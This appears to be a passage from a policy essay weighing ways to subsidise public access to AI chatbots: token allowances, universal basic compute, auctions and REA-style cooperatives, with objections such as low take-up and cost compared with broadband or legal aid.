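The choice of model affects the cost of a subsidy far more than any other factor. Opus 4.5 costs 75 times as much per token as the cheapest model. A government could give 50 million people a basic chatbot for less than the ACP cost, but giving them what a well-equipped business uses would cost several times as much as the ACP, and they would need a newer model the following year.

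Prices have changed since late 2025. Roytburg reports that prices for business customers fell 41 percent between March and September 2026. If prices for basic models fell by the same percentage, the $5.4 billion would drop to about $3.2 billion. This is only a rough estimate, because the 41 percent is an average over many models.

The token rows also assume that people use their whole allowance, but most wouldn't. At California State's price of $1.80 a month, 50 million accounts would cost about $1.1 billion a year. The government would save most of the difference by paying for tokens only as people use them, but it would then have to budget for the possibility that people start using agents.

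### Shares, auctions and cooperatives

Sam Altman has proposed universal basic compute, which would give each person a share of the computing that runs a future model. On a podcast in May 2024, he said people could use their share, resell it or donate it to something like cancer research. According to Frazier, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has proposed a "dynamic auction system" to spread the benefits of advanced AI. Ali's argument about the REA suggests another option, in which local cooperatives buy AI for their members.

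| Question | Token floor | Universal basic compute | Auction | Cooperative buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who comes first? | everyone at once | everyone at once | presumably the highest bidders | places that can organise |
| What does the subsidy buy? | monthly use | a share of computing | nothing, unless bidders get public money | start-up costs |
| Who pays, and for how long? | developers or phone customers, indefinitely | unsettled | users | members, after an initial loan |
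| Which complements come with it? | none | none | none | local advice and training |
| Who controls the service? | users, among certified providers | whoever runs the model | whoever runs the auction | members, within the supplier's terms |

A share of computing grows as suppliers build more data centres, so people don't fall as far behind as they would with a fixed number of tokens. The right to resell it makes the scheme less predictable. A family short of money would have the most reason to sell, perhaps to a company that wants to run more agents. The family might well be better off with the cash, but the scheme would then be a basic income initially paid in computing. Frazier objects to the scheme because he thinks it is dangerous for a single private company to hold that much power over people's access.

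An auction is a sensible way to ration computing among companies but a poor way to guarantee access, because people bid according to how much money they have as well as how much they would benefit. The Kenyan households did the same when they considered the price of electricity. An auction could work for poor people if the government gave everyone the same number of credits to bid with, which would make it a token floor with a changing price.

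Cooperative buying would follow the REA model most closely. Ali reported in 2021 that more than 100 electric cooperatives already sold broadband. Cooperatives also know their members. A cooperative could negotiate a bulk price for AI, help people to use it and change supplier if the terms got worse.

An AI cooperative should probably buy access wholesale rather than run its own computers, just as most REA cooperatives bought their power rather than generating it. At India's subsidised price, eight powerful processors cost less than $6,000 a month, or about $7 each for 800 members, the size of a typical early REA project. They could run a good open-weight model, but it would be weaker than the best commercial ones, and the processors would sit idle while the members slept. A large supplier can use those hours to serve customers elsewhere.

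Governments can also pay for models directly. In September 2025, Switzerland's public universities released Apertus, a model trained on text in more than 1,000 languages. Anyone can download and run it, so no company or foreign government can withdraw it. It is weaker than the leading developers' models because a university budget can't match theirs. It is more useful as a backup, and for languages those developers neglect, than as a replacement for their models.

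### Objections to paying for access

Some of the money would pay suppliers for things they already give away. If a company offers $4 worth of free use a month and drops that offer once the government pays $10, the user gains only $6 and the company saves $4. Frazier's answer is portability, which is a good but partial solution. A company that cut its free service could lose customers to a rival, but portability works less well if all the large companies cut their free services together. The government could also pay only for use above what free tiers provided before the scheme began, but this would be hard to enforce as products changed.

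Low take-up is a more serious problem. By most estimates, fewer than half of eligible households joined the ACP, even though it gave them $30 a month towards something most of them wanted. An AI allowance would interest fewer people, since many who are online don't even use the free chatbots. Low take-up wouldn't waste much money, because unused tokens needn't cost anything, but the benefit would go mainly to people who already use AI a lot. The remedy is to spend part of the budget on the kind of help Dine recommends, or on something like the REA's travelling shows, and to aim it at poorer people than the REA did.

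AI prices are falling fast. For basic uses, this is a largely sound reason for the government to wait, but it also means that a guaranteed minimum of access would be cheap. Waiting is riskier where people use AI against each other, as in a dispute between a tenant and a landlord. If a government does act, it shouldn't fix a price for years ahead, which is what Congress did when it set the REA's interest rate at 2 percent.

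The hardest objection to answer is that $6 billion a year could do more elsewhere. It would pay for about 1.25 million broadband connections at BEAD's average cost, or restore the ACP discount for more than 16 million households. It is more than ten times what Congress gives the Legal Services Corporation, which funds lawyers for poor people in civil cases such as evictions. This last comparison is a problem for Frazier's argument because eviction is one of his main examples.

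In reply, he cites work by the Stanford law professor Julian Nyarko, in which law professors preferred AI's answers to complex legal questions over other professors' answers 75 percent of the time. If a tenant could get advice that good for a few dollars, spending the money on AI would help far more people than spending it on lawyers. But a tenant facing her first eviction may not be able to tell a good answer from a bad one, as the professors could, and a chatbot can't speak for her at a hearing. Funding legal aid offices that use AI might achieve more than spending the same money on lawyers or tokens alone, and a trial comparing the three would cost little next to $6 billion.
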